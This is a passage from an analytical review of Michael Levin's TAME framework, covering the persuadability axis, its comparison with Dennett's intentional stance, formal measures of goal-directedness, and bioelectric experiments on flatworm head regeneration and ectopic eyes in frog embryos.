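The axis of persuadability is continuous, and Levin marks four representative points on it. They range from systems that people can change only by altering their parts to systems that people can change by giving them reasons.

| System | What works | What the experimenter must know | What the system does for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Altering the parts | How the parts produce the behaviour | Runs as built |
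| Homeostatic circuit (one that holds some quantity steady) | Changing the setpoint | How to read and rewrite the setpoint | Reaches the new value and holds it |
| Trainable animal | Signals, rewards and punishments | What the animal can notice and what it wants | Changes its own behaviour with experience |
| Reasoning human | Argument | The person's language and which reasons matter to them | Works out what follows and revises plans or goals |

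Levin does not say what a persuader must know, so that entry extends his reasoning. About the animal, he says only that the trainer must supply rewards and punishments and need not know how the animal changes its goals in response.

A clockmaker has to understand the gears to make a clock strike every half hour instead of every hour. Anyone can make a room warmer by turning up the thermostat, without knowing whether the heater burns gas or oil. A dog's owner can teach it to sit without knowing where in its brain the habit is stored. Mentioning that the last train isn't running may be enough to get a colleague to leave for the station early. The colleague will pack, move a meeting and warn the family without further instructions. Levin points out that such a message carries little energy compared with the change it brings about.

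The experimenter needs to know less about the machinery at each point, but what they still need to know can be hard to find out. Living tissue has no labelled setpoint like the dial on a thermostat, so the experimenter has to discover where the tissue stores its target and in what form. They can then leave the construction to the cells. In *Cognition all the way down*, the writer Melanie Challenger's (2023) joint interview with Levin and Dennett, Levin said that his group can get flatworms to regrow with two heads. The researchers don't know how to build a two-headed worm, he said, "but the collective does".

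A single system can respond to several kinds of intervention, which makes it unclear where it belongs on the axis. A doctor can replace a man's hip, treat his fever with a drug that lowers his body's temperature setpoint, reward him for exercising, or persuade him to stop smoking. In the lab's FAQ, Levin gives two answers, the highest level of cognition that it is helpful to attribute and the level of the most efficient model. These can differ. The most efficient model of a worn-out hip is mechanical, and argument can't repair it. The "highest level" answer is more sensible because it places the man at the human end of the axis as long as argument sometimes works where other interventions can't.

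### Mental terms as protocols

Levin concludes that describing something in mental terms amounts to proposing a protocol for interacting with it. In his view, someone who says that a tissue remembers or that a dog wants something is naming the tools they intend to use, and other people can see how well those tools work. For example, someone who says "the dog wants a biscuit" is proposing to offer one as a reward for sitting. If the dog ignores the biscuit, the owner should try another reward or another description.

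In *Living Things Are Not Machines*, Levin advises readers to hire only an orthopaedic surgeon who sees the body as a mechanical machine, and only a psychotherapist who doesn't. Suppose a woman breaks her leg in a car crash and afterwards can't bear to drive. The surgeon needs to know about loads and angles, and can fix the leg without asking what she remembers of the crash. The therapist needs to know what she remembers, because no operation on the leg will get her driving again. Levin thinks it is a mistake to ask which of them is right about what she really is.

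If mental terms are protocols, then claims that a system has a mind are provisional, because someone may find a better tool later. They are also relative to an observer, because what a tool achieves depends partly on who is using it and for what. And they are plural, because several descriptions of one system can each work well for a different job. Levin denies that this means "anything goes", because people can't choose how well a tool works. For example, deciding to treat a broken leg with psychotherapy won't make the leg heal.

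Levin uses frog embryos to illustrate the role of the observer. When biologists used Pax6, a gene that can trigger eye formation, only a region at the front of the embryo seemed able to make an eye. With electrical prompts, almost any tissue could, even gut or tail. He concludes that a system's competence has no single correct value and reflects what an observer has detected. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that observers with limited tools underestimate what a system can do, because an underestimate implies a correct value.

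Levin would also drop the quotation marks that biologists put around mental terms. He sees no sharp difference between a cell that knows something and one that "knows" it, only a difference in how useful the description is. He says Newton did not invent "gravity" for falling objects and "shmavity" for the moon. This is a good reason to look for a common theory, but Newton had a law that gave correct numbers for both the moon and a falling apple, and TAME does not yet have an equivalent for cells and people.

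### A minimum and a list

Levin and Resnik make the framework more definite with a list of 26 characteristics associated with intelligence. Above the minimum of persistence and plasticity, the list includes having several ways to reach a goal, as when an animal cools down by sweating, panting or sitting in the shade. It also includes learning and novelty. Their example of novelty is a bird trapped in an airport that builds its nest on a steel beam. Later entries include delayed gratification, language and the ability to think about one's own thinking. Roughly, the more of these characteristics a system has, the more intelligent it is.

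Items on the list do not necessarily require the ones before them. Consciousness is eleventh and mental representation is thirteenth, but Levin and Resnik say that mental representation need not involve consciousness. They give flatworm tissue as an example of such representation because it stores a pattern of what to rebuild after an injury.

Levin and Resnik call goal-directedness a family-resemblance concept, an idea they borrow from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Members of a family may share a nose, a build or a way of walking without all having any one feature in common. So Levin and Resnik offer typical characteristics of goal-directedness rather than necessary and sufficient conditions. They think the search for such conditions has produced only "a barrage of definitions, counterexamples, and refinements", which is a fair description of what happened to Nagel's account of goals.

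But their minimum works as a definition because they also say that the lowest forms of intelligence need nothing more, which makes it both necessary and sufficient for minimal intelligence. Family resemblance describes the rest of the list well, but critics can still look for counterexamples to the minimum, as they did with marbles and pendulums.

The minimum also separates TAME from panpsychism, the view that mind is present in all matter. Levin is less strict in the FAQ, where he says that even bowling balls have "nano-goals" because they follow energy gradients. The designer of a roller coaster has to get the cars up the hill but can trust them to get down by themselves. Having a tiny goal may not be the same as having intelligence, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. Still, describing the cars as having goals adds nothing to what the designer can already predict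 from physics, so TAME's own procedure seems to count against that description.

### Morgan's Canon and animism

Many scientists would start by assuming the lowest mental capacity that explains an animal's behavior, as Morgan's Canon recommends. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had good reasons for this rule. He watched his fox terrier discover by accident that it could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head, then get quicker with practice. A passer-by who saw only the practiced trick might have thought that the dog understood latches.

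Levin and Resnik object that a chemical account is always available afterwards, for a human decision as much as for a regrowing limb. If a chemical account were enough to rule out a mental one, nobody would have a mind. This is a good objection to biologists who use Morgan's Canon to keep mental terms out of cell biology. It is less effective against Morgan, who was comparing psychological processes, such as trial-and-error learning and reasoning, and was not proposing to replace psychology with chemistry.

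Their other worry is that a low initial estimate of a system's cognition can keep people from looking for evidence against it. People who are sure that gene networks can't learn will never try to train one, so they will never find out that they were wrong. Levin calls this a Type 2 error, the statistical term for missing a real effect.

Animism, the belief that minds or spirits are present throughout nature, leads to the opposite mistake. An animist might waste time reasoning with a thermostat and, like a strict follower of Morgan, has little reason to test their assumption. Levin and Resnik therefore reject both as starting points. They want experimenters to try tools from physics, cybernetics, behavioural science and even psychoanalysis, and keep whichever prove useful.

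Having no default is hard in practice, because nobody can try every tool on every system. Levin's laboratory starts from the hypothesis that the tools of behavioural science will often work on tissues, partly because most other laboratories don't try them. This is a reasonable way to divide the work of a field, but it also means that his group is likely to find more hidden abilities than others do, and to follow more false leads.

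### Dennett's intentional stance

Levin calls his approach a variant of Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts what a system will do from the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation. The London Review of Books' *I’ve Been Thinking* gives the example of a crowded street on a rainy day. We assume that people want to stay dry and believe they'll get splashed near the kerb, so we can predict where they will walk without knowing anything about their brains.

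Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with two other ways of making predictions. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that a thing will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock. TAME uses finer categories. It places trainable animals between the thermostat and the reasoner, and a trainer can succeed with rewards without assuming that the animal acts rationally on a set of beliefs. TAME also gives more weight to control. Besides predicting that pedestrians will avoid the kerb, an engineer would want to know whether a sign, a railing or a fine is the best way to move them. When more than one stance works, experimenters can choose between them by comparing how much effort each takes.

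Levin and Dennett (2020) set out their common ground in *Cognition all the way down*, where they argue that biologists should treat cells and tissues as "agents with agendas", even if unthinking ones. They point out that biologists already describe antibodies as seeking and cells as figuring out where they are. These descriptions often lead to insights, but biologists insist that they are only metaphors. Levin and Dennett think this caution has become too restrictive, and compare it to behaviourism, which discouraged psychologists from explaining people's behaviour by their hopes and plans. *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), a summary of the essay, quotes their warning that treating cells "like dumb bricks" has practical disadvantages. Another summary, *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), makes clear that they don't claim cells are conscious.

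Dennett and Levin differ over where the inquiry should end. Dennett told Challenger that asking questions in mental terms is a beautiful way to get a preliminary picture, but that "in the end, we want to get to mechanism". His method was to trick the system into a false belief. The experimenter can then learn from its mistakes what information it uses and how, which is a clue to the mechanism. In the same interview, Levin said that biologists who stop at biochemistry have merely picked a favourite level, since they could go further down into physics. He pointed out that physicists discovered the laws of thermodynamics because they did not insist on tracking every molecule in a gas. Levin thinks a description in terms of goals may be the best place to stop, and he expects some kinds of control to be possible only at that level.

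This is partly a difference of emphasis, because Dennett also said that nobody will make sense of a machine with trillions of parts one part at a time. The difference is clearer in his earlier work, where he explained an intelligent system by dividing it into simpler and simpler agents until he reached parts so "dumb" that a mechanical account was enough. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) argue that this picture is hard to reconcile with his later suggestion that even neurons might need an intentional description. TAME does not require agents to give way to mechanical parts at any particular level, as long as goal-based tools remain useful.

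Levin has since moved further from Dennett. In the FAQ, he suggests that minds are patterns in a non-physical "Platonic space", which he compares to the realm of mathematical truths, and that these patterns affect physical events. Dennett, who told Challenger that he wanted to throw out dualism but keep the mind, would probably have resisted this. Someone who rejects the idea of Platonic space could still train a gene network successfully, because the experimental procedure does not depend on it.

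### Whose purposes count?

TAME measures success partly by control, so somebody has to decide what the system should do. In the FAQ, Levin frames the question as how to persuade the system "to do what you want it to do". Two observers with different purposes could therefore give different answers about the same system.

Often the answers are compatible. Gershenson, in *On the Notion of Cognition*, holds that observers can judge a system cognitive only within a context. A bee is cognitive when it navigates but not when it sits in front of a chessboard. These judgements don't conflict, just as a ladder can be long enough for the window but not for the roof. Gershenson goes further than Levin by saying that usefulness is not what matters, and that even a rock "knows" how to fall if people find a context in which that makes sense. TAME's comparison of costs and benefits rules out this description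 of the rock, at least when Levin applies it strictly.

A harder case involves two people who want different things from the same animal. Suppose a dog panics at fireworks. A vet who needs it calm tonight gives it a sedative. A trainer who wants it calm next year plays recordings of fireworks, quietly at first, and rewards it for staying relaxed. Each has chosen the best protocol for their purpose. The vet would be wrong only to conclude that the dog is just a chemical system, because the sedative would work whether or not the dog could learn. If the vet says that no amount of training will help and the trainer says that six weeks will be enough, they do disagree, and they can find out who is right by training the dog.

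So both observers can be right, as long as they specify the purpose, tools and effort their claims assume. Anyone can then check the claims, whatever they want from the dog. An observer's purpose determines which results are worth having and how much effort they justify, but not what the training will do. TAME is therefore less relativistic than some of Levin's remarks suggest, such as his statement that descriptions of a system are about "us and our intentions" as much as about the system.

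The observers need not be human. Levin and Resnik include parasites, and Levin told Challenger about bacteria that live on flatworms and have evolved to hijack the system that determines where heads grow. When the bacteria become too numerous, the worms can grow extra heads. A biologist may want a normal worm while the bacteria thrive on an abnormal one, but both can exploit the fact that a signal can change where the worm's cells build a head.

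The biologist's and the bacterium's purposes are not the worm's own, and some researchers think a system's own purposes are what matter. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that he understands agency as the capacity to act in the world for one's own reasons. On this view, someone who measures outside control could mistake being easy to manipulate for having a mind. An interrogator may quickly persuade a gullible prisoner and get nowhere with a loyal one, but that doesn't mean the loyal prisoner has less of a mind.

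Levin could reply in several ways. The interrogator can predict the loyal prisoner's silence by attributing loyalty, and TAME counts prediction as well as control. TAME also treats the ability to reach a goal despite interference as a sign of agency, so the prisoner's resistance can be evidence of agency. In the FAQ, Levin says that at the human end of the axis, a relationship in which each side can change the other's mind replaces control. These replies address the prisoner's case, but the last one makes the test less exact, because it is much harder to judge how well a relationship is going than whether a dog has sat down.

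Outside control and a system's own purposes are also more closely connected than the objection suggests, because the first can depend on the second. Suppose a gamekeeper stretches a net across a gap in a hedge to catch a hare. The gamekeeper's purpose makes a hare in the net count as success. But to drive the hare there, the gamekeeper has to approach from the opposite side, which works only because the hare is trying to get away.

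## Can the usefulness of ascribing goals be measured?

Under TAME, a mental description is useful to the extent that it improves prediction and control, but Levin's ratio of results to effort is informal. Without a measure, the claim that a goal description is useful is very hard to refute. A biologist who trains a gene network can call a weak response a small success and, if there is no response, can say that nobody has found the right training method yet. Several groups have therefore tried to quantify goal-directedness. Their measures give definite answers, but only after someone chooses what to compare the system with.

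### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's stances into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They treat a system as something that receives inputs and produces outputs step by step, and compare two kinds of description of it. A device description gives the probability of each possible next output, based on the inputs and outputs so far. An agent description specifies a goal and a model of the surroundings, and predicts that the system will usually choose one of the actions that best serve the goal, allowing for some rate of mistakes.

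Nobody knows in advance which rule or goal is the right one, so the calculation averages over many. Each device description has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The device score *D* is the weighted average of the probabilities that these descriptions gave to the observed outputs. The agent score *A* is the same kind of average over agent descriptions. For an observer who starts out thinking that "agent" and "device" are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

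P(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

In an invented example, a beetle walks up a T-shaped maze five times. The food is in the left arm on two runs and in the right arm on three, with a patch of shade in the opposite arm each time. The beetle goes to the food on every run. An observer considers two goals, weighted equally, and two rules, also weighted equally.

| Description | Probability of the five observed choices |
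|---|---|
| Goal: reach the food, with one mistake in ten | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 |
| Goal: reach the shade, with one mistake in ten | 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 |
| Rule: choose an arm at random | 0.5⁵ = 0.031 |
| Rule: turn left nine times in ten | 0.9² × 0.1³ = 0.0008 |

The averages are *A* = 0.295 and *D* = 0.016, so the probability that the beetle is an agent is 0.95. If the beetle behaves the same way but the observer adds a third rule, "turn towards the stronger smell of food", which also allows one mistake in ten, *D* rises to 0.208 and the probability falls to 0.59.

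The thermostat's probability of being an agent is close to one half for the same reason. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" predict much the same behaviour and are about equally simple. Watching the thermostat for longer doesn't help, because each new observation changes both scores alike, so only the weights can separate them. In the general version of the method, each extra bit needed to write down a description halves its weight. If the rule takes one bit more than the goal, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is two thirds.

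Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a simulated maze with four balloons, which were the possible goals. A device's next move depended on its last move and the kind of square directly in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles, the method gave odds of hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 900 to one that it was an agent. When it moved at random, the method gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device. Neither kind of description predicted the random moves well, but the method can only classify the triangle as an agent or a device.

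The comparison also somewhat favored the agent descriptions, which could use the whole map, while the devices could detect only what was one square ahead. A device with a separate instruction for every square could also have gone straight to the balloon, but such a long list of instructions would start with a low weight.

### Chance as the baseline

Chis Ciure and Levin measure how much more cheaply a system reaches its goal than a blind search would. They define search efficiency as

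*K* = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

where τ_blind is the expected cost of reaching the goal by random moves and τ_agent is the expected cost for the system itself. A *K* of 0 means that the system does no better than chance, and each further point means that it is ten times more efficient. To calculate *K*, a researcher has to specify the possible states, the moves between them and their costs, the moves that are physically impossible, and which states count as success. The blind searcher must face the same restrictions as the real system.

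Their simpler example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical signal. The trip is 100 micrometres, or about ten cell lengths. An amoeba wandering at random spreads out at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. At the faster rate, the trip would take 250 minutes (100² divided by 40), or 15,000 seconds. An amoeba that follows the signal takes about 100 seconds. The ratio is 150, so *K* is 2.18. At the slower rate, the ratio is 200 and *K* is 2.30.

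Their other example is a flatworm that loses its head in a barium solution and grows a new one that tolerates barium. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in the new head. Chis Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires one particular combination of ten of them, out of about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms take 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds, so *K* is about 21.

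They call this estimate conservative, since more than ten genes may be involved. But the comparison also favors the worm, because the blind searcher gets no hint when it is getting closer. A more plausible alternative would be a general stress response, in which cells adjust a few ion channels until conditions improve. A high *K* shows that the worm does far better than chance, but a mechanical description might explain that just as well as a goal description. *K* measures how well a system performs and doesn't show how much a goal description adds to a mechanical one.

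*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also uses chance as the baseline, but it scores predictions rather than speed. It takes the average logarithm of the probability that the best goal-based model gives to the system's actions, and subtracts the same average for random choice. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The goal-based model scores −0.50 and random choice scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69.

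### Persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, put numbers on persistence and plasticity, the two signs of a goal-directed system that Nagel had named. Their formula for persistence is

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

where *G* is the number of moves towards the goal, *N* is the total number of moves, and *R* is the chance that a random move would go towards the goal. Plasticity is 1/*S*, where *S* is the extra length of path that a system travels for each extra unit of distance between its starting point and the goal. A system that always goes straight to its goal has a plasticity of 1.

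For *E. coli* bacteria swimming towards a chemical attractant, the formulas gave a persistence of about 0.04 along most of the channel, which means that about 52 of every 100 moves went the right way, compared with 50 by chance. Plasticity was 0.714. For a person trying to find a heat source under a metal plate by touching the plate with one finger, persistence at moderate distances ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 over 40 runs, but plasticity was only 0.176.

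The bacteria were therefore less persistent than the person but more plastic. Lee and McShea don't read much into the comparison between species, because the tasks were so different, but they conclude that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components and comes in degrees. They also say that researchers can't use their numbers to tell whether a system is goal-directed, because researchers have to assume that it is, and know where the goal is, before measuring anything. This limits the formulas to comparing cases that people already agree about, such as the same bacteria in a steep and a shallow gradient.

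### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes asking whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping the water, but it would stay as it was if someone widened the pipe, so by this test it is not an agent. The paper uses this example to object to Orseau and colleagues' approach, which considers only what a system actually does.

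A thermostat also fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The same could be true of the flatworm, since evolution may have done part of the search that *K* counts as the worm's.

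More recent experiments have applied interventions to artificial agents. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model find its way to a goal square on a grid. They rotated and reflected the grids and swapped the start and goal squares, and found no significant change in performance. This suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of particular grids. They then added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards it. These figures don't determine whether an observer should call the key a weak second goal or a distraction from the only goal.

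LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, use a more general kind of intervention. They draw a boundary around part of a simulated system, flip a single bit on one side, and trace how far the effects spread in each direction. They prove that, when disturbances are unpredictable and call for different responses, a controller can succeed only if information about the disturbance reaches its output. They also construct controllers with identical information flow but opposite results. A thermostat with its wires reversed would be an everyday example. Its heater responds to the sensor as reliably as a working thermostat's but makes a warm room warmer, so an experimenter who measured only responsiveness could not tell the two apart.

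### A ball, a lookup table and a clumsy pursuer

A ball rolling downhill is an awkward case for the measures that use chance as a baseline. Suppose it rolls straight down in 100 equal steps. A random walker that starts at the top and can't go any higher needs 10,000 steps on average to reach the bottom. The ball's *K* is therefore 2, nearly as high as the amoeba's, and its persistence is 1, the maximum. But gravity stops the ball from rolling uphill, so arguably the random walker shouldn't be able to go uphill either. Its path is then identical to the ball's, and *K* is 0. Persistence is undefined, because *R* is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

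This is a sensible correction, but the amoeba's chemistry also biases its movements, and nobody builds that bias into the baseline. The best reason for treating the ball and the amoeba differently is that the slope is outside the ball, while the sensing machinery is inside the amoeba. That reason requires the researcher to draw a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Orseau and colleagues' method does better here because it compares goal-based explanations with mechanical ones. They point out that saying a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly.

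A machine could win at Go by looking up each position in an enormous table of moves. It would behave just like a player who is trying to win, so a measure based only on behaviour must give both the same score. Orseau and colleagues' method would probably class the table as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than the table. They make a similar point about a real Go-playing network that responds to each position without looking ahead.

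But this result depends on the description language. If only the length of a description counts, a short device program can include instructions for working out the winning moves, so the agent description has at most a limited advantage. If computing time counts too, agents can gain an unfair advantage, because the method doesn't count the time they spend planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest lowering the weight of every goal to compensate. A fixed table fails Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would keep playing the same moves even if someone changed the rules so that those moves lost. The choice of variables matters as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score if its supposed goal can concern its own outputs, so the table would have the goal of producing exactly the moves it produces.

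A clumsy pursuer tests whether a measure distinguishes lack of skill from lack of a goal. In the balloon maze, the triangle once took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the odds still favoured its being an agent by about 98,000 to one. That is stronger support than for the triangle that went straight to its balloon, partly because a longer journey provides more evidence. *K* doesn't adjust for clumsiness, so a slow pursuer gets a low score. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always reaches it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. They mention that a minus sign for worse-than-random performance would separate the two.

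*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with clumsiness more directly, by comparing an agent's performance with what its abilities would allow. An agent scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it does no better than random. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks can therefore build a poor tower and still score 1. The method requires a separate estimate of the agent's abilities, which is easier to get for a language model than for a regenerating limb.

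### Where the philosophical choices go

The table shows how far some of these results move when a researcher changes one choice and leaves the observed behaviour alone.

| Original result | Changed choice | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues: a triangle that heads for one balloon and then another is a device, by about a trillion to one | Agents may switch goals on the way | It is an agent, by about 700 trillion to one |
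| Chis Ciure and Levin: the amoeba's *K* is 2.18 to 2.30 | A different standard formula for the random walk | 1.88 to 2.00 |
| Chis Ciure and Levin: the flatworm's *K* is about 21 | Tolerance needs five genes, or two, instead of ten | About 8.6, or 0.1 |
| Lee and McShea: the bacteria's plasticity is 0.714 | The arbitrary finishing line is further up the gradient | 0.502 |

The amoeba's score hardly changes, so its advantage over random wandering doesn't depend on the details of the formula. The flatworm's score depends almost entirely on the number of genes. If two genes were enough, the worm would do little better than blind search. The triangle's result reverses when we allow for a change of mind, which is a reasonable allowance that people routinely make when they watch one another.

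Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that to measure agency, an observer must choose where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Without these choices, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of doing so. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that researchers can measure how well a formal model fits a system, but cannot measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse that approaches a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter could separate these goals by offering other food, but every experiment leaves finer distinctions untested.

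The measures therefore still depend on philosophical choices, but putting those choices in the model is an improvement because other people can see them, change them and repeat the calculation. Chis Ciure and Levin make this point in defence of *K*, and the flatworm's score shows why it matters. A quantity can also be real even if it depends on a frame. Speed depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting it between frames. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have even a mathematical definition of a frame for agency.

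A score can't settle what the word "cognition" should mean. Chis Ciure and Levin concede that *K* does not automatically amount to cognition in their critics' stricter sense, and Searle could accept every number above and still deny that an amoeba has beliefs. But comparing a goal description with mechanical rivals can show that the description isn't useful. Adding the smell rule cut the beetle's probability of being an agent from 0.95 to 0.59, and a critic with a better rule could lower it further.

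## What has the engineering approach achieved in experiments?

Levin and his colleagues have changed how many heads a flatworm grows, made frog embryos grow eyes on the gut, and got adult frogs to regrow much of a lost leg. Levin and Resnik credit these results to the engineering approach. The interventions could work even if the experimenters didn't need to think about goals and memories to come up with them, and the original papers give some evidence about whether they needed to.

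### Voltages in tissues

Every cell has a voltage across its membrane, because channels and pumps leave different amounts of charged atoms, such as potassium and sodium, inside and outside. The inside is usually negative. A cell is depolarised when its inside becomes less negative and hyperpolarised when it becomes more negative. Nerve cells change their voltage rapidly when they fire. In most other cells the voltage changes slowly, and *Mechanisms Underlying Influence of Bioelectricity in Development* (2022) describes growing evidence that these slow changes influence how embryos develop. Neighbouring cells share their voltages through gap junctions, small channels that connect the insides of the cells. A whole tissue can therefore have a pattern of voltages. When experimenters alter this pattern by opening or blocking channels, pumps or junctions, the cells sometimes build a different structure.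 In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (2025), Levin describes such patterns as storing rough anatomical setpoints.

The idea that electricity affects anatomy is much older than his laboratory. More than a century ago, the biologist T. H. Morgan suggested that differences in electrical potential might explain why a regenerating animal grows a head at one end and a tail at the other. In the 1940s and 1950s, Marsh and Beams used electrical signals to control the head-to-tail direction of flatworm pieces, as *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* (2012) recounts.

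### Flatworms with a hidden change

Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a small piece. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms and kept the middle pieces for three days in octanol, a drug that blocks gap junctions (*Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, 2017). They then moved the pieces to plain water, where about a quarter grew a head at each end.

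Octanol leaves the worms within a day and, according to *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015), does not alter their genetic sequence. But when Durant and colleagues cut the worms again up to eight weeks later, the drug's effects were still there.

| Worms | Treatment after cutting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 593 untreated worms | Octanol | 25% grew two heads, 72% grew one, about 3% had no clear shape |
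| 100 two-headed worms | Plain water | All grew two heads |
| 155 one-headed worms from the octanol group | Plain water | 23% grew two heads |
| 439 one-headed worms from the octanol group | Octanol again | 24.5% grew two heads |
| 102 two-headed worms | A drug that hyperpolarises cells | 34% grew one head |
| 102 two-headed worms | The solvent without the drug | All grew two heads |
| 100 one-headed worms from the octanol group | The hyperpolarising drug | 1% grew two heads |

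The most surprising result is that octanol had changed the 155 one-headed worms, although the change was invisible until they were cut again. Some of their pieces then grew two heads in plain water, whereas untreated pieces of this size always grow one. Durant and colleagues call these animals cryptic worms. Experimenters usually assume that the drug failed to affect such animals. The proportion that grew two heads stayed at about one in four in later rounds of cutting. If an experimenter kept one piece from each cryptic worm every time, about 42 in 100 would still have one head after three more rounds (0.75³).

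The researchers looked for the hidden difference and found normal activity in the head and tail genes they tested, and a normal distribution of dividing stem cells. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that in the cryptic worms that went on to grow two heads, the tail was depolarised, as a head normally is. The dye shows only the outermost layers of cells, and some untested gene could also differ. Still, the effect of the hyperpolarising drug is good evidence that voltage is a cause and not just a marker, because the worms it returned to one head kept growing one head through at least four more rounds of cutting.

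In this case, the language of memory came before the experiment, since Durant and colleagues set out to test whether voltage gradients across the body act as "a kind of pattern memory". Researchers who think of the gradients as a memory have a reason to look for one even in an animal whose appearance shows no sign of it.

They also describe the worm as having a bistable switch, meaning a circuit with two stable states. A simple equation for such a switch is

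d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³

where *x* is the state of the circuit and *t* is time. Left alone, *x* settles at −1 or 1. If something pushes it from −1 to just above 0, it carries on to 1 by itself and stays there after the push ends. Suppose −1 means "grow a tail at the rear wound" and 1 means "grow a head". An electrical engineer with this picture would expect a brief dose of octanol to have a permanent effect, and would probably try an opposite push to reverse it.

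With only two states in the model, the engineer would have less reason to cut the normal-looking worms again, because a one-headed worm would be one whose switch never flipped and should go on growing one head. Explaining the cryptic worms requires a third state, in which the outcome is random. Durant and colleagues propose a model in which, roughly, a signal from the head end normally prevents the rear wound from growing a head or a tail at random, and a depolarised tail interrupts that signal.

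The cryptic worms are also hard to explain with a simple goal description. If they had stored "two heads" as a setpoint, they should grow two heads every time, but they do so only about a quarter of the time. The idea of a memory gave the researchers a reason to look for a hidden change, though they needed a circuit model to explain what they found.

Some of the credit belongs to earlier work. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* had already described two-headed worms that kept growing two heads in plain water, and the drug that hyperpolarises cells and could produce headless worms. Combining the two was a natural next step. Marsh and Beams provide independent evidence that electricity can affect which end grows a head, but they did not study cryptic worms, so their work does not replicate this result.

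### Eyes on the gut

The eye experiments began when Pai, Aw and colleagues, using a dye to map voltages in frog embryos, noticed two small patches of cells where the eyes would later form (*Transmembrane voltage potential controls embryonic eye patterning in Xenopus laevis*, 2012). These cells were about 10 millivolts more negative than their neighbours.

To find out whether the patches mattered, the researchers depolarised them. They injected four-cell embryos with messenger RNA carrying the instructions for making one of two ion channels. When they injected the two cells that give rise to the eyes, 46 to 48 per cent of the tadpoles had malformed eyes. Injecting the other two cells had no significant effect.

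They then tried to produce eyes elsewhere. After they injected all four cells with RNA for a faulty potassium channel, about 20 per cent of the embryos grew extra eye tissue, such as a lens or a patch of pigment, and 7.5 per cent grew complete extra eyes. Some of these eyes were on the gut, and some tadpoles had lens tissue in the tail. Embryos injected with RNA for proteins that have no role in setting the voltage had no eye abnormalities.

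The extra eyes could have been a side effect of that particular channel, so the researchers tried several unrelated channels, most of which also produced eyes. Adding a second channel that pushed the voltage back cut the rate of extra eyes from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. In a separate test, a drug that blocks calcium channels reduced the proportion of embryos with extra eye tissue from 17 of 72 to 2 of 44. This suggests that the voltage change works by letting calcium into the cells.

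Pai and colleagues treated voltage as a signal and asked whether biologists could start an eye with fewer signals than the mix of proteins they already used. They could ask this without thinking of cells as having goals. Someone who saw the two patches under the dye could reasonably have thought of copying their voltage elsewhere in the embryo.

Their proposed explanation is also a circuit, in which the eye gene Pax6 and the voltage pattern sustain each other. Disabling Pax6 removed the negative patches, and changing the voltage altered where Pax6 was active. The circuit could keep a group of cells on the path to becoming an eye after the original trigger has gone.

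Levin and Resnik contrast this kind of trigger with the careful control of many cells or genes that they think the mainstream approach might require. But molecular biologists already had a simple trigger in Pax6, and weren't proposing to build an eye cell by cell, which would certainly be more complicated. The voltage experiments replaced Pax6 with a trigger that works in far more of the embryo.

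*Neurally Derived Tissues in Xenopus laevis Embryos* (Pai, Vandenberg and colleagues, 2012) found that the voltage signal usually appears on the right side first. This follow-up came from the same laboratory, so it isn't an independent replication.

### A leg after one day of treatment

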